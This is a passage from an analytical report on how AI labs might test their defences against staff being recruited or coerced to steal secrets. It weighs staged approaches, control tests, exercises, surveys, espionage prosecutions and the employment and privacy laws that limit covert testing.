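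The record of the results would also be a security risk. Under TIBER-EU, a tester's report describes weaknesses in a bank's systems, and the ECB considers it so sensitive that the bank must control who reads it and when they destroy it. A bank can repair a server, but a list of engineers who accepted money for secrets would remain useful for years, and it would be one of the most useful documents a foreign intelligence service could steal from a lab. An outside firm that works for several labs might also hold a copy. The ECB asks intelligence providers to screen their staff and destroy what they hold at the end of a contract, but the firm's employees could also be recruited or coerced.

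### Whether milder tests escape these objections

Advocates of simulated approaches can reply that hardly anybody proposes to threaten engineers, and that using a fake recruiter or a curious stranger at a conference avoids almost all of these problems. They are largely right. Such tests resemble the phone calls and in-person ruses that TIBER-EU already allows. They need not involve bribes, threats or anybody's relatives, and the lab's consent removes most of the legal obstacles, although employment and privacy law may still restrict the tests. An employee who unwittingly discusses her research with a tester may be embarrassed afterwards, but she has not had to fear for her family. However, these tests measure alertness and reporting rather than loyalty, so advocates who rely on them can't also claim that testing will identify the staff who would betray the lab.

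The line between a mild test and a staged bribe is hardest to keep when the test is an offer of paid consulting. An invented firm that pays a lab employee $300 for an hour of general advice about the AI industry has not bribed anyone in the ordinary sense. But if the tester then asks how a particular lab trains its models, the same fee starts to look like payment for a secret. A tester who is improvising may cross that line without noticing, particularly if her employer judges her by how much she gets people to say.

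The employee may be the one who proposes a bribe. A fake recruiter might ask an engineer a harmless question about his work, and he might reply that he could send something much more interesting for the right price. If the recruiter names a figure, she turns a test of discretion into a staged bribe. If she drops the conversation, he may guess that it was a test, or look for another buyer. The lab could have her break off at the first mention of money for secrets and pass the exchange to someone with the authority to investigate. It would need to set that rule and choose that person before she sends her first message.

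## The case for exercises, surveys and tests of controls instead

If a lab never sends fake recruiters to its staff, it does not have to decide how far a fake recruiter may go. People who favour this approach assume that someone on the staff will sooner or later work for an adversary, willingly or under threat. They would test what that person could take from the lab, and study staff only by methods that staff know about, such as group exercises and surveys.

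### Why assume that someone will say yes

Suppose 500 people at a lab have access to something worth stealing, and a recruiter has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding with each of them. The chance of recruiting at least one is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If better vetting and training halved each person's risk, it would still be about 92 percent. Even if each person's risk were one in a thousand, it would be 39 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, but it would have to be very low before a lab this size could plan on having no recruited insiders.

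Halving the risk would still help a lot, since the lab would have half as many spies on average. But its expected loss depends on how many people are recruited, how much each can take, and how likely each is to get away with it. If the loss is the product of these three, halving any one of them halves it. A lab can measure the last two without offering anyone a bribe.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this view considerable support. They say planted employees remain difficult to detect even at the fourth of their five security levels, and they rely mainly on compartments to limit what such a person can collect. But they do not propose giving up other tests. Each of their levels builds on the matching level of RAND's 2024 report, which includes staged reporting drills and occasional integrity testing. Using tests of controls instead goes further than RAND does.

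### How a test of controls works

Suppose a lab wants to know what a recruited member of its data team could steal. Managers find a volunteer on that team, who agrees in writing to play the part and can withdraw at any time. She has only her ordinary access. The lab gives her a signed letter to show any guard who stops her, and asks permission from any cloud company whose systems she will use. It then plants a fake, secretly marked training recipe in a part of the network she is not supposed to reach, so that a successful theft does no damage.

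An outside red team can act as her handler, because a real recruit would have a professional telling her what to try. Over several weeks she collects what she can, looks for the marked recipe and tries to get it out of the building. She might copy files to a personal cloud account, as Linwei Ding did at Google. She could also have a second volunteer use her badge while she is away, as prosecutors say Ding did.

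The organisers log everything she reaches and when. Afterwards they compare the log with the security team's records to see who noticed and when. In a hypothetical example, she opens a summary of the recipe on the second day and finds the full version on a forgotten shared drive on the sixth. Monitoring software raises an alert on the seventh day, and an analyst reads it on the sixteenth. The lab has detected the theft ten days after it happened, too late to stop it. It now knows to close the drive and find out why nobody read the alert for nine days.

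Security firms already sell tests like this. Evolve Security's *Insider Threat* offers "assumed breach" engagements that start with the access of an ordinary employee, a privileged contractor or a compromised IT administrator. The firm says they show what an insider could achieve and how quickly monitoring would detect it, though that is a sales description, not evidence. There is a little evidence that simple methods can be effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which authorised hackers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking at it. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes.

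The volunteer has consented to the test, but her colleagues have not. If she asks a friend on another team for a document and he sends it, the test has deceived him and caught him breaking a rule. A lab that values openness could tell all staff that such tests happen, though not when, and leave the friend's name out of the report. A stricter lab could limit her to its systems and forbid her to ask colleagues for anything, but the test would then miss one of the easiest ways to steal.

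### What there is to test at each security level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through their five levels. At an imaginary company, one team has developed a training recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The table shows what she receives at each level and adds what a volunteer in her job could test.

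| Level | What Dr Chen receives | What a volunteer in her job could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full recipe, which any employee who logs in can read | How many teams' secrets she can open before anyone asks why |
| 2 | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader | Whether the other team sends the full recipe if she simply asks |
| 3 | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel | Whether requests to several compartments raise an alert, and who acts on it |
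| 4 | A summary that two people approve, with a marker unique to her copy | Whether the lab can trace a leaked copy to her |
| 5 | A summary on removable media, under a two-person rule | Whether she can get anything without going through the handover |

A lab that has not yet limited which staff can see which secrets would learn little from a test. If most of its code sits in one repository, as it reportedly did at OpenAI, the volunteer could read much of it in an afternoon.

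A lab can test other measures in the RAND benchmarks in much the same way. At level 3, security staff make spot checks of workspaces, devices and the handling of sensitive material, so the volunteer can leave a marked printout on her desk and see how long it stays there. At level 4, people in powerful roles must take leave so that a stand-in can notice misuse. The volunteer could set up a copying job before her leave to see whether her stand-in notices it. Level 4 also includes canary traps, in which the lab gives people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, and watches for a version to turn up outside. She can give hers to the red team and see whether the lab traces it back to her.

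Opening the most sensitive material at level 4 requires two people. If recruiters succeeded with one person in a hundred, and each success were independent, they would recruit both members of a given pair only one time in 10,000. But a recruiter who controls one member can ask her which colleague is short of money. She may also be able to mislead an honest partner about what they are opening. A lab could test this by having a volunteer play the recruited member, working with either a partner who does not know about the exercise or a second volunteer.

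Tests of controls work least well for knowledge that people carry in their heads. Even at level 5, a recruited insider can give away what she knows from her own compartment. The lab could ask the volunteer to write down, without notes, everything she could tell a rival, and have an expert judge how far that would get the rival. If it would get the rival most of the way, the lab needs to divide the work differently.

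These measures are also intrusive. The level 4 benchmark includes a surveillance programme that combines data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Guards may search people's bags and clothing as they leave secure areas. At level 5, staff might have to live on or beside the site. An engineer could reasonably prefer an occasional fake recruiter to an employer that reads her messages, although she would at least know about the monitoring and could object or leave.

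### Tabletop exercises on coercion

A test of controls works the same way whether an engineer has been bribed or threatened, because she would take the same files either way. A threatened engineer might come forward if she thought the lab would help her, and a tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out whether it could.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes packages for tabletop exercises, with scenarios and discussion questions that organisations can adapt. CISA (2021) counted more than 100 sample situation manuals in its library, and the available scenarios include insider threats. Players read a manual that sets out the scenario, while facilitators and evaluators keep some material to themselves. But "insider threat" is a broad label, and CISA's *COVID-19 Insider Threat Active Shooter Tabletop Exercise* (2023) deals with an armed attacker. A lab that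 wanted to practise for coercion would probably have to write its own scenario.

The story might begin with an engineer whose cousin phones to say that two officials have visited the engineer's father and asked about her job. The next day a stranger sends her her father's address and asks for the name of a colleague. Before any discussion, the facilitator asks everyone to write down whom the engineer should tell. If the head of security writes "the hotline", the personnel manager writes "her manager" and two engineers write "nobody", the lab has already learned that its staff disagree about whom she should tell.

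The facilitator can then make the exercise harder by having the engineer ring the hotline on a Sunday night. She asks whether she will lose her access to the code, whether the company will go on sponsoring her visa, and whether anyone can help her father. The participants should be the people who would have to answer her in a real case, including lawyers and whoever deals with the police. They may discover that nobody has considered how to help relatives, or that the lab automatically suspends the access of anyone who reports a threat. Suspension protects the lab's secrets in the short term, but it also discourages her colleagues from reporting threats. The organisers should not ask staff to play themselves, because some may really have family at risk.

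Level 4 of the RAND benchmarks requires staff with access to the most sensitive material to disclose every relationship that could expose them to coercion. An exercise can show what happens to a disclosure, such as who reads it and whether the employee hears back. Staff are unlikely to keep disclosing if the only result is a note in their file.

Other people's interests can conflict with the engineer's. *When the Threat Comes From Inside, Trust Is the First Casualty*, a training vendor's page, describes an exercise in which players must choose between secretly watching a suspected insider to build a case and stepping in at once to prevent a theft. A lawyer warns them against driving the employee to resign, a privacy officer warns that intrusive monitoring could break the rules, and the employee complains of retaliation, which may entitle the employee to whistleblower protection. A coerced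 engineer would pose a similar dilemma, since investigators may want to see the blackmailer's next message when she wants the messages to stop.

These discussions test the lab's plans much better than they test whether staff would have the courage to report a real threat. The engineers are speaking in front of their managers, so most of them will say they would report it.

### Surveys with invented stories

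A lab can learn more about reporting by asking staff what they expect other people to do. In a vignette survey, researchers give each person a short invented story and change one detail at random. Half the staff might read about a threatened engineer whose company promises she will keep her job if she reports the threat, while the other half read the same story without the promise. Everyone then says whether they think she would report it.

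Because each respondent gets a version at random, the researchers can attribute a large difference in the answers to the promise. With 500 people reading each version, and answers split roughly evenly, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points either way. If the promise raised the share of respondents expecting a report from 50 to 65 percent, the survey would almost certainly detect an effect. It would not show that 65 percent of threatened engineers would report, because vignettes are better for comparing policies than for forecasting behaviour.

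### The list experiment

Asking people about their own loyalty is harder. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts someone's answer only when four conditions all hold. The person must have somebody in mind who might judge the answer, think they could learn or infer it, believe they prefer a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. All four are likely to hold when an employer asks engineers whether they would sell a secret.

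Researchers designed the list experiment to remove the second condition. They divide the staff at random into two halves and show one half four harmless statements, such as "I have spoken at a conference this year" and "I cycle to work". The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I would give an outsider unpublished work for enough money". Each person reports only how many statements are true of them, so someone who answers "two" has not revealed which two.

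The random split should make the halves similar, so the average count on the long list minus the average on the short list estimates the share of people for whom the fifth statement is true. If the long list averages 1.82 and the short list 1.80, the estimate is 2 percent.

The trouble is noise from the harmless statements. Suppose each half has 500 people and the counts in each have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

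1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.124,

or about 12 percentage points either way. An estimate of 2 percent therefore comes with an interval from about −10 to +14 percent. A lab could not tell whether none of its staff would sell a secret or one in seven would. To narrow the margin to 2 points, it would need about 19,000 people in each half. If it surveyed only the 60 people with the most sensitive access, the margin would be about 51 points.

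A direct question can do better than a list experiment even when many people lie. Blair and colleagues note that underreporting equals the true share multiplied by the proportion of those people who lie. If 2 percent of 1,000 staff would sell a secret and half of them deny it, a direct question would give an estimate of about 1 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. That is half the true share, but it is usually much closer than a list experiment would get. If all of them deny it, however, the estimate is zero whatever the true share.

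Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on subjects including prejudice, vote buying and drug use. The bias in direct answers was typically under 10 percentage points. At the usual sample sizes, list experiments were far less accurate overall, even assuming they had no bias of their own. Engineers may have more to lose than most of those respondents, but if the true rate is 2 percent, false denials can't bias the result by more than 2 points.

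List experiments can also be biased because a longer list may produce higher counts simply by being longer. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, found clear evidence of this in a face-to-face survey in Singapore, though only among people with little education. The bias may therefore matter less for research scientists than for a lab's whole workforce, which includes people without degrees who have keys to the building. Researchers can compensate by adding a statement that is true of nobody to the shorter list.

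Careless answers are a problem in any survey. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, points out that a common statistical model for list experiments depends on assumptions about people who choose every statement or none, and some may do so because they are in a hurry. If the true rate of disloyalty is 2 percent, a few such people could easily outnumber the disloyal ones.

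### Stated intentions and conduct

People often misreport even their own past behavior. Blair and colleagues cite early American election surveys in which respondents' answers overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, and an analysis of earlier studies in which 30 to 70 percent of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use. These figures cover past behavior and don't measure how well intentions predict conduct, which is harder to judge because the conduct has not happened yet.

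An engineer who says she would never sell a secret may sincerely believe it, because she has never been in serious debt or had anyone threaten her father. Making the survey anonymous would not make her answer more accurate, since she isn't hiding anything. To check such answers, a lab would have to link them to named people and wait for real recruiters to approach those people, which would remove the anonymity that made them willing to answer.

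Surveys are much more useful for questions that staff can answer from experience. A lab can ask whether they know whom to call, whether they think a report would damage their careers, and whether they have ever received a suspicious approach and kept it to themselves. If 20 percent of 1,000 people answered yes to the last question, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points. The lab could then compare the answers with the reports its security team received.

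### Behaviour under real pressure

Advocates of simulated approaches to staff can object that these methods don't show how an employee would behave if a stranger offered her real money or implied a threat to her father. A volunteer knows she will keep her job, players in a tabletop exercise know the caller doesn't exist, and people answering a survey are guessing how they would react. A lab could do well on all these measures and still employ somebody who would accept the first serious offer.

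A lab's safety should not depend on how one employee would respond to recruitment or coercion. Her decision matters less if she can reach only one compartment, needs a partner to open the most valuable files and sets off an alert that someone reads the same day. Testing these controls also covers planted employees and people who are already stealing, whom a fake recruiter would miss. The milder simulated approaches don't show how people behave under real pressure either.

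This reply works better for model weights than for ideas, because a researcher has to understand a training method to improve it. If a recruiter wants what she knows, the lab's best protection is for her to report the first odd conversation. A tabletop exercise can show that somebody will answer the hotline, but not that she will call it. A fake recruiter who asks a few harmless questions could give the lab some evidence of whether she would.

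## The case for leaving live approaches to state counterintelligence

Some people would leave every live approach, in which a fake recruiter tests a member of staff, to a counterintelligence service such as the FBI or Britain's MI5. The service would stage one only when it had a factual basis for suspecting a particular person, and everyone else at the lab would get training and exercises instead. A service has legal powers that a security firm lacks, it answers to prosecutors and courts, and it may know which real recruiters are active and how they work. Court records from three operations give some idea of how much these advantages matter.

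### An engineer run against his recruiter

In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades for jet engines, received a LinkedIn invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. He replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. In China he met a man who called himself Qu Hui, and he came home with $3,500 for his travel and his talk. Davis (2024) explained in the federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Xu* that Qu Hui was really Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu and his colleagues had been inviting foreign aviation experts to China since 2013 to obtain their employers' secrets.

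The FBI looked into the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate and later received a non-prosecution agreement. On the FBI's instructions, he told Xu he would like another exchange. With GE's help, Zheng emailed Xu a two-page company document labeled with a warning against disclosure, according to the Department of Justice. Xu then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer, and later for the computer itself, which Zheng was to bring to a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu at the FBI's request in April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes.

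A jury convicted Xu, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. On appeal he challenged how prosecutors had framed the charges, the testimony of a retired CIA officer and the length of the sentence. He did not challenge the sting, so the appeals court did not rule on the sting when it upheld the judgment.

No lab could have run this operation. A company can't promise an employee that prosecutors won't charge him, and it can't have a foreign intelligence officer arrested in Belgium. The operation also caught a real recruiter, whose phones held evidence of his attempts on other companies, whereas a simulated approach by an employer can at best reveal something about the employee.

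The promise not to prosecute may be the most useful part for a lab. An employee being blackmailed by a recruiter over a small improper step is more likely to come forward if the authorities can promise not to prosecute her, whereas a lab can promise only that she will keep her job.

Still, Zheng's first mistake was failing to report a LinkedIn message, and a lab could test for that with a fake recruiter of its own. His later role also carried a risk for his family. He had visited family in China on the same trip, and agents found photographs of him and his family among Xu's things. Before a lab encourages an engineer to play along with a real recruiter, it should consider whether doing so could put the engineer's family in danger.

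### A scientist who thought he was working for Mossad

Stewart Nozette had worked on secret American satellite programmes and held clearances up to top secret. NASA's inspector general began investigating him for fraud in 2006. Agents who searched his home in February 2007 found classified documents, then learned that in 2002 he had sent an email threatening to take a classified programme abroad and sell it, according to the Department of Justice's *Noted Scientist Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage* (2011). Prosecutors listed further grounds for suspicion in the *Government's Reply to Defendant's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2012). Nozette had taken unreported cash from an Israeli-owned aerospace company for ten years, and had said that if the government jailed him for fraud he would move to India, Israel or China and "tell them everything".

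On 3 September 2009 an undercover FBI employee phoned Nozette, posing as an officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They had lunch at a Washington hotel that day. Over the next six weeks the FBI left him lists of questions and two cash payments, $2,000 and then $9,000, and he answered with secret and top-secret information. He had also asked for a foreign passport. At the last meeting he said that his earlier figure of $50,000 was too low and suggested up to $2 million, which was 1 percent of the $200 million the government had spent. Agents arrested him soon afterwards.

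Nozette's lawyers gave a different account in the *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (2012). They said a year of almost constant surveillance had turned up nothing that reasonably suggested espionage, and that the FBI then approached him while he was desperate because he was awaiting sentence for fraud. He offered several times to help with unclassified material, but the agent told him at least 11 times that he wanted only classified or hidden information. FBI behavioural specialists had advised the agents to flatter him. The agent brought an expensive bottle of wine and, knowing Nozette was Jewish and his family had long supported Israel, appealed to his feelings for the country.

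Prosecutors answered that Nozette's email and his payments from the aerospace company had made Israel the logical choice. Nozette told the undercover agent, "I thought I was working for you already." He also described his choice as voluntary about 39 times. During those weeks he had about 65 contacts with the agent handling his fraud case, but he never mentioned the supposed Mossad officer to that agent.

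Both accounts can be true. According to the Federation of American Scientists report *Scientist Stewart Nozette Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*, the agreed statement of facts records that Nozette was at first wary of giving up classified information, but it calls his concerns "purported" and says they were "soon assuaged". The judge never had to decide whether the FBI had entrapped him because Nozette pleaded guilty under an agreement that fixed his sentence at 13 years. His lawyers conceded that there was "something for both sides" on entrapment.

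The case also illustrates how state supervision works. Before and during the operation, prosecutors took advice from the Justice Department's professional responsibility office on how to deal with a man who already had a lawyer in the fraud case. Afterwards they had to hand over transcripts and internal emails, including one in which an agent made fun of Nozette's naivety. A security firm whose testers mocked an engineer would probably never have to show anyone the emails. But this disclosure came after the arrest, and only because prosecutors had brought charges.

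### A guard whom nobody had to persuade

David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin, photographed secret documents at night and sent information about embassy staff to the Russian embassy. The discovery of a letter he had written to a Russian military attaché in November 2020 made investigators suspicious and led to a joint British and German investigation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *British embassy guard who spied for Russia jailed 13 years* (2023).

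In August 2021 the investigators staged a visit to the embassy. An MI5 officer using the name Dmitry posed as a Russian who wanted to pass secrets to Britain, and met a member of staff while Smith was there. Smith had to photocopy a document for Dmitry and secretly kept an extra copy. He was also told to throw away the packaging of a SIM card that Dmitry had received, but he kept it. Over two days he used his phone to film the security footage of the visit, focusing on Dmitry's face.

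Dmitry did not offer Smith anything or ask him to do anything disloyal. He gave Smith an opportunity and let him decide what to do with it, so Smith could hardly claim, as Nozette's lawyers did, that an agent had worn down his resistance. A second officer, "Irina", approached Smith directly and asked for help with a leak that might damage Russia, but none of the eight offences to which Smith pleaded guilty concerned her.

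In *R -v- David Smith*, the judge, Wall (2023), treated the four sting offences as a continuation of what Smith was already doing and sentenced him to a total of 13 years and two months. Smith's lawyers asked for leniency because the authorities had kept him in his post while they suspected him. Wall refused, saying Smith had decided to keep offending. Wall added that he had "rightly not been told" how the investigators worked, except where it mattered to the case.

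A lab could use Dmitry's method on someone it has reason to suspect, for example by letting him hear of an invented project and watching whether he copies its files. Like the embassy, it would have to let the suspect keep his access during the test. Smith's embassy spent £820,000 repairing its security after he was caught. If the suspect can reach model weights, a few more weeks of access could cost a lab far more, so its managers may prefer to lock him out and give up the chance to gather evidence.

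### Suspects and workforces

In all three cases, investigators had grounds for suspicion before the live approach. The FBI knew about Zheng's trip before it used him against Xu, and it had Nozette's documents and email before anyone phoned him. Investigators also had Smith's letter before Dmitry's visit. This earlier evidence made the results easy to interpret. When Smith copied Dmitry's document, Wall could see it as the latest of many thefts. If an engineer with a clean record accepts money from a fake recruiter, the lab has no earlier evidence to compare it with and can't easily tell whether the engineer was already a spy or became one because of the test.

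The cases therefore offer little guidance on how a whole workforce would behave. They are also skewed, because the public mostly hears about stings that end in a conviction. If Nozette had reported the call on the first day, there would have been no trial and perhaps no public record of the test.

A predicate also takes time to appear, and more time to act on. The FBI phoned Nozette two and a half years after the search of his home. Nine months passed between Smith's letter and Dmitry's visit, and Smith had been collecting documents since 2018. Zheng had already copied his files when the FBI first spoke to him. A lab's most valuable secret may be a training method that a rival could use within months, so a service that waits for grounds will often act after the secret is lost. People who favour leaving approaches to the state have to rely on something else, such as staff reports or good access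 controls, to produce those grounds.

### What the June 2026 memorandum offers labs

American labs now have an official route to some state help. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump directed the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. He gave them until 3 October. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises on AI, "assisting with personnel vetting", joint research, and better security for data centres.

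Vetting means checking someone's history and contacts before giving them access, and it need not involve any deception. A counterintelligence service could help a lab with this. It might know, for instance, that the "university official" who keeps writing to a researcher works for a foreign ministry, which a private background check is unlikely to discover. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation about an employee's access. That would suit labs in California, where the law can oblige an employer to show an employee what an outside investigator found.

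A recommendation without reasons is hard to check, though. If an engineer loses access to her project on an agency's advice, the lab can't tell her why and may not know itself. If the agency has confused her with someone with the same name, she can't point out the mistake.

The memorandum does not mention staged approaches. Trump addressed it to the FBI director, among others, but left the FBI, which ran the operations against Xu and Nozette, off the list of those who must build the partnerships.

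### Why a partnership would not settle the matter

Agencies must carry out the memorandum under existing law, so a lab that signs up gives them no new power over its staff. Even without the lab's agreement, the FBI could already investigate an employee it suspected of espionage. For employees whom nobody suspects, an agency would have to rely on the lab's permission, which would not cover threats from a government officer, just as it would not cover threats from a private tester.

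An agency could probably run at least the milder tests, as advocates might reply, using realistic cover stories drawn from real cases, but the lab would learn less from them than from its own. Prosecutors in the Nozette case held back a classified supplement on entrapment, and Wall approved of hearing little about the Smith investigation. Services have good reasons for such secrecy, since a published method soon stops working. But a lab needs the results of a reporting drill to be disclosed, because it has to act on them. An agency might share them with a few cleared managers, but outsiders could not compare one lab with another or check a lab's claim that its staff had done well.

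Staff may object more to a government tester than to one their employer has hired, because an employer can dismiss them but the state can also prosecute them or cancel their visas. Foreign employees had a recent reason for unease. On 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, as Just Security recounts. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

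The Nozette operation would not reassure them either. The FBI had evidence pointing to Israel, but its agent still used Nozette's religion and his dead parents' loyalties to win him over. An engineer born in Tehran or Shanghai could reasonably wonder which of her attachments an agent would use. If she thinks reporting a strange message will lead the FBI to question her about her family, she may delete it. Before a lab passes staff reports to an agency, it should be able to tell staff what the agency will do with their names.

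## What employment and privacy law lets an employer test covertly

A lab that doesn't want to involve the government can hire a security firm to run a mild test. Suppose a tester poses as a headhunter and writes to 200 randomly chosen employees about a well-paid job at another company. She asks those who reply a few questions about their current work. She never offers money for a secret or threatens anyone, so she should avoid the criminal offences that limit staged bribes and threats. After a month the firm gives the lab a file showing who replied, what each person disclosed and who reported the contact to the security team.

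Most of the legal risk comes from recording staff members' results by name. Labs have offices in several countries, and laws on background checks, surveillance and staff representation differ greatly between California, Germany and Britain. In all three, a lab is on the safest ground if it has told staff that it runs such tests and receives only totals rather than each person's results.

### California's rules on background checks

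Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs reports that outside firms prepare about a person. Section 1786.2 of the California Civil Code defines these as reports containing information on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" obtained "through any means". An agency is anyone who regularly collects such information for a fee and passes it to others. An employer uses a report for employment purposes when deciding whether to hire, promote, reassign or keep someone.

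Read literally, these definitions probably cover the headhunter file. An engineer who tells a stranger about an unpublished training method has revealed something about her discretion, if not her character. The firm collected the information for a fee, and her managers would be tempted to look at it before moving her to more sensitive work.

The firm might reply that it sells security assessments and that a few messages reveal nothing about anyone's character. It might also argue that the Act protects people who have "made application" for a job, which sounds more like candidates than staff. This second argument is weaker, since employment purposes under the Act include retention. In 2018, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Act was too vague in a case about a bus company's checks on drivers it already employed.

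If the Act applies, section 1786.16 requires the lab to give each employee a separate written disclosure before it orders the report. The disclosure must give the investigating firm's name, address and phone number, and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The employee must then authorise the report in writing. If she ticks a box asking for a copy, the lab has to send her one within three business days of receiving the report. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that she can ask for a copy even if the lab takes no action against her.

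A lab could meet the disclosure and consent requirements without ruining the test. It could ask everyone to sign a form in January that names the firm and warns that testers may contact staff under false names, then start the test in June. Lawyers might dispute whether such a general form describes the "nature and scope" of a particular test. The requirement to give employees copies of their reports is a bigger problem, because an engineer who receives hers during the test can warn her colleagues. The firm would have to hold back all its reports until the last day of the test.

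An employee can sue a lab that skips these steps for her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is more, so 200 individual claims could cost the lab $2 million.

The Act has an exception for reports that an employer orders because it suspects the subject of wrongdoing, so it doesn't cover random testing. CalChamber's *Investigating Employee Wrongdoing or Harassment* warns that even in a real inquiry, employers still owe notices to other employees if they obtain reports about them. A lab that suspects one engineer of selling secrets can therefore hire a firm to investigate her without telling her first, but it can't use that suspicion to justify testing her whole team.

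The lab could avoid most of this by asking the firm for totals. A report that 60 of 200 people replied and 12 told the security team contains nothing about any one person, unless the group is so small that people can guess who did what. Keeping the names but promising to use them only for training is a poor substitute, because section 1786.16 lets people order these reports only for a purpose on the Act's list. If the file counts as a report and the lab disclaims any employment purpose, it may have no right to order the file.

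A lab could also have its own security team pose as the headhunter. According to Seyfarth, the Act applies to an employer's own inquiries only when they involve certain public records, such as arrests and court judgments. But an engineer is more likely to recognise a colleague's voice than a stranger's.

### The complaint to the Senate

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, thinks the Act already hinders much more ordinary checks. He co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies and universities defend against economic espionage. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) asked Congress to override the Act so that technology companies could check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. He argued that the Act in effect prevents such checks, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment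 candidate".

Lyons overstates what the Act does. An employer may order the check if the candidate authorises it, but can't withhold the outside firm's findings from her. His worry is still reasonable, because a candidate planted by a foreign service would learn from her copy which of her connections the lab had found and which it had missed. But an honest candidate has an equally good reason to want the copy, because she can correct mistakes in it. The Supreme Court noted that California's legislators also intended the copies partly to protect against identity theft.

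Just Security suggests a narrower change. Congress would override only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles, so other lab staff, such as cooks and accountants, would keep the protections. Neither proposal mentions staged approaches, and a law written for checks on foreign ties would not obviously let a lab deceive its staff.

### Federal law and the other American limits

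The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on reports that companies sell about individuals, also requires notice and consent for many employment checks. In December 2003 Congress removed these requirements for investigations of suspected employee misconduct and of compliance with the law or an employer's pre-existing written policies, according to FindLaw's *Investigating Employee Wrongdoing and Workplace Misconduct*.

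The part about written policies gives a lab its best argument under federal law. If a lab has a written rule that staff must report every recruitment approach, it can describe the headhunter test as an investigation of whether they comply. It should adopt the rule well before the test, since CalChamber expects punished employees to argue that no such policy existed when the investigation began.

In 2015, however, Federal Trade Commission staff called the exclusion "a narrow technical correction" and read it as covering only current employees, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC closes investigation against health care provider*. On that reading, a lab couldn't rely on it to test candidates. If the lab punishes an employee partly because of the report, it must give her a summary of the report's "nature and substance", though Littler's *FACT and how it affects FCRA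 and employment investigations* notes that the summary can leave out some sources. California's Act also applies, and its exception has no equivalent of the federal provision on written policies.

California also licenses private investigators. Section 7521 of its Business and Professions Code defines their trade to include paid inquiries into a person's honesty, integrity, trustworthiness or loyalty, which fairly describes the headhunter test. A firm of former hackers may well have no licence, and doing this work without one is an offence. The lab's own employees don't need one for work they do only for the lab.

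Section 2930 of California's Labor Code covers shopping investigators, people who pose as customers to test shop staff. An employer who disciplines or dismisses someone because of such an investigator's report on her honesty must first give her a copy. An engineer tested by a fake headhunter might argue that the headhunter was in effect a shopping investigator. The lab would have the stronger argument, since the headhunter didn't pose as a customer, but it would lose little by giving her a copy anyway.

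California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, so the tester can't secretly record a phone call with the engineer. She can keep the messages the engineer sends her. This makes a test conducted by message easier to document, although it misses people who would say things on the phone that they wouldn't put in writing.

After a covert test, a lab might want to give a polygraph to the employees who did badly. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a polygraph, and from punishing someone who refuses one. Its national-defence exemption lets the federal government test employees of certain defence and intelligence contractors for counterintelligence purposes, but a Pentagon contract doesn't give a lab the right to test them itself. A private employer may ask a particular employee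 to take a polygraph while it investigates a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if she had access to what was lost and the employer reasonably suspects her. Failing to report an invented headhunter causes no such loss, so it would not justify a request under this exemption.

The polygraph law mostly does not cover written honesty questionnaires, which may be what RAND means by "employee integrity testing." A more clinical test could count as a medical examination under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which lets an employer require current staff to take one only if it is job-related and necessary for the business. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had given a well-known personality test to staff seeking promotion. The court treated the test as a medical examination because psychologists also use it to diagnose mental illness.

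### German cases on honest cashiers

German judges have come closest to ruling on a test like the headhunter's. In a case that reached the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), a company secretly put extra change in a saleswoman's till to see whether she would hand it over, and dismissed her when she didn't record it. According to the trade magazine SBZ, the court held that an employer may secretly test its staff's honesty and doesn't need the works council's consent, provided it uses no technical aids. The saleswoman still won, because the company couldn't prove beyond doubt that it had put the extra money in the till.

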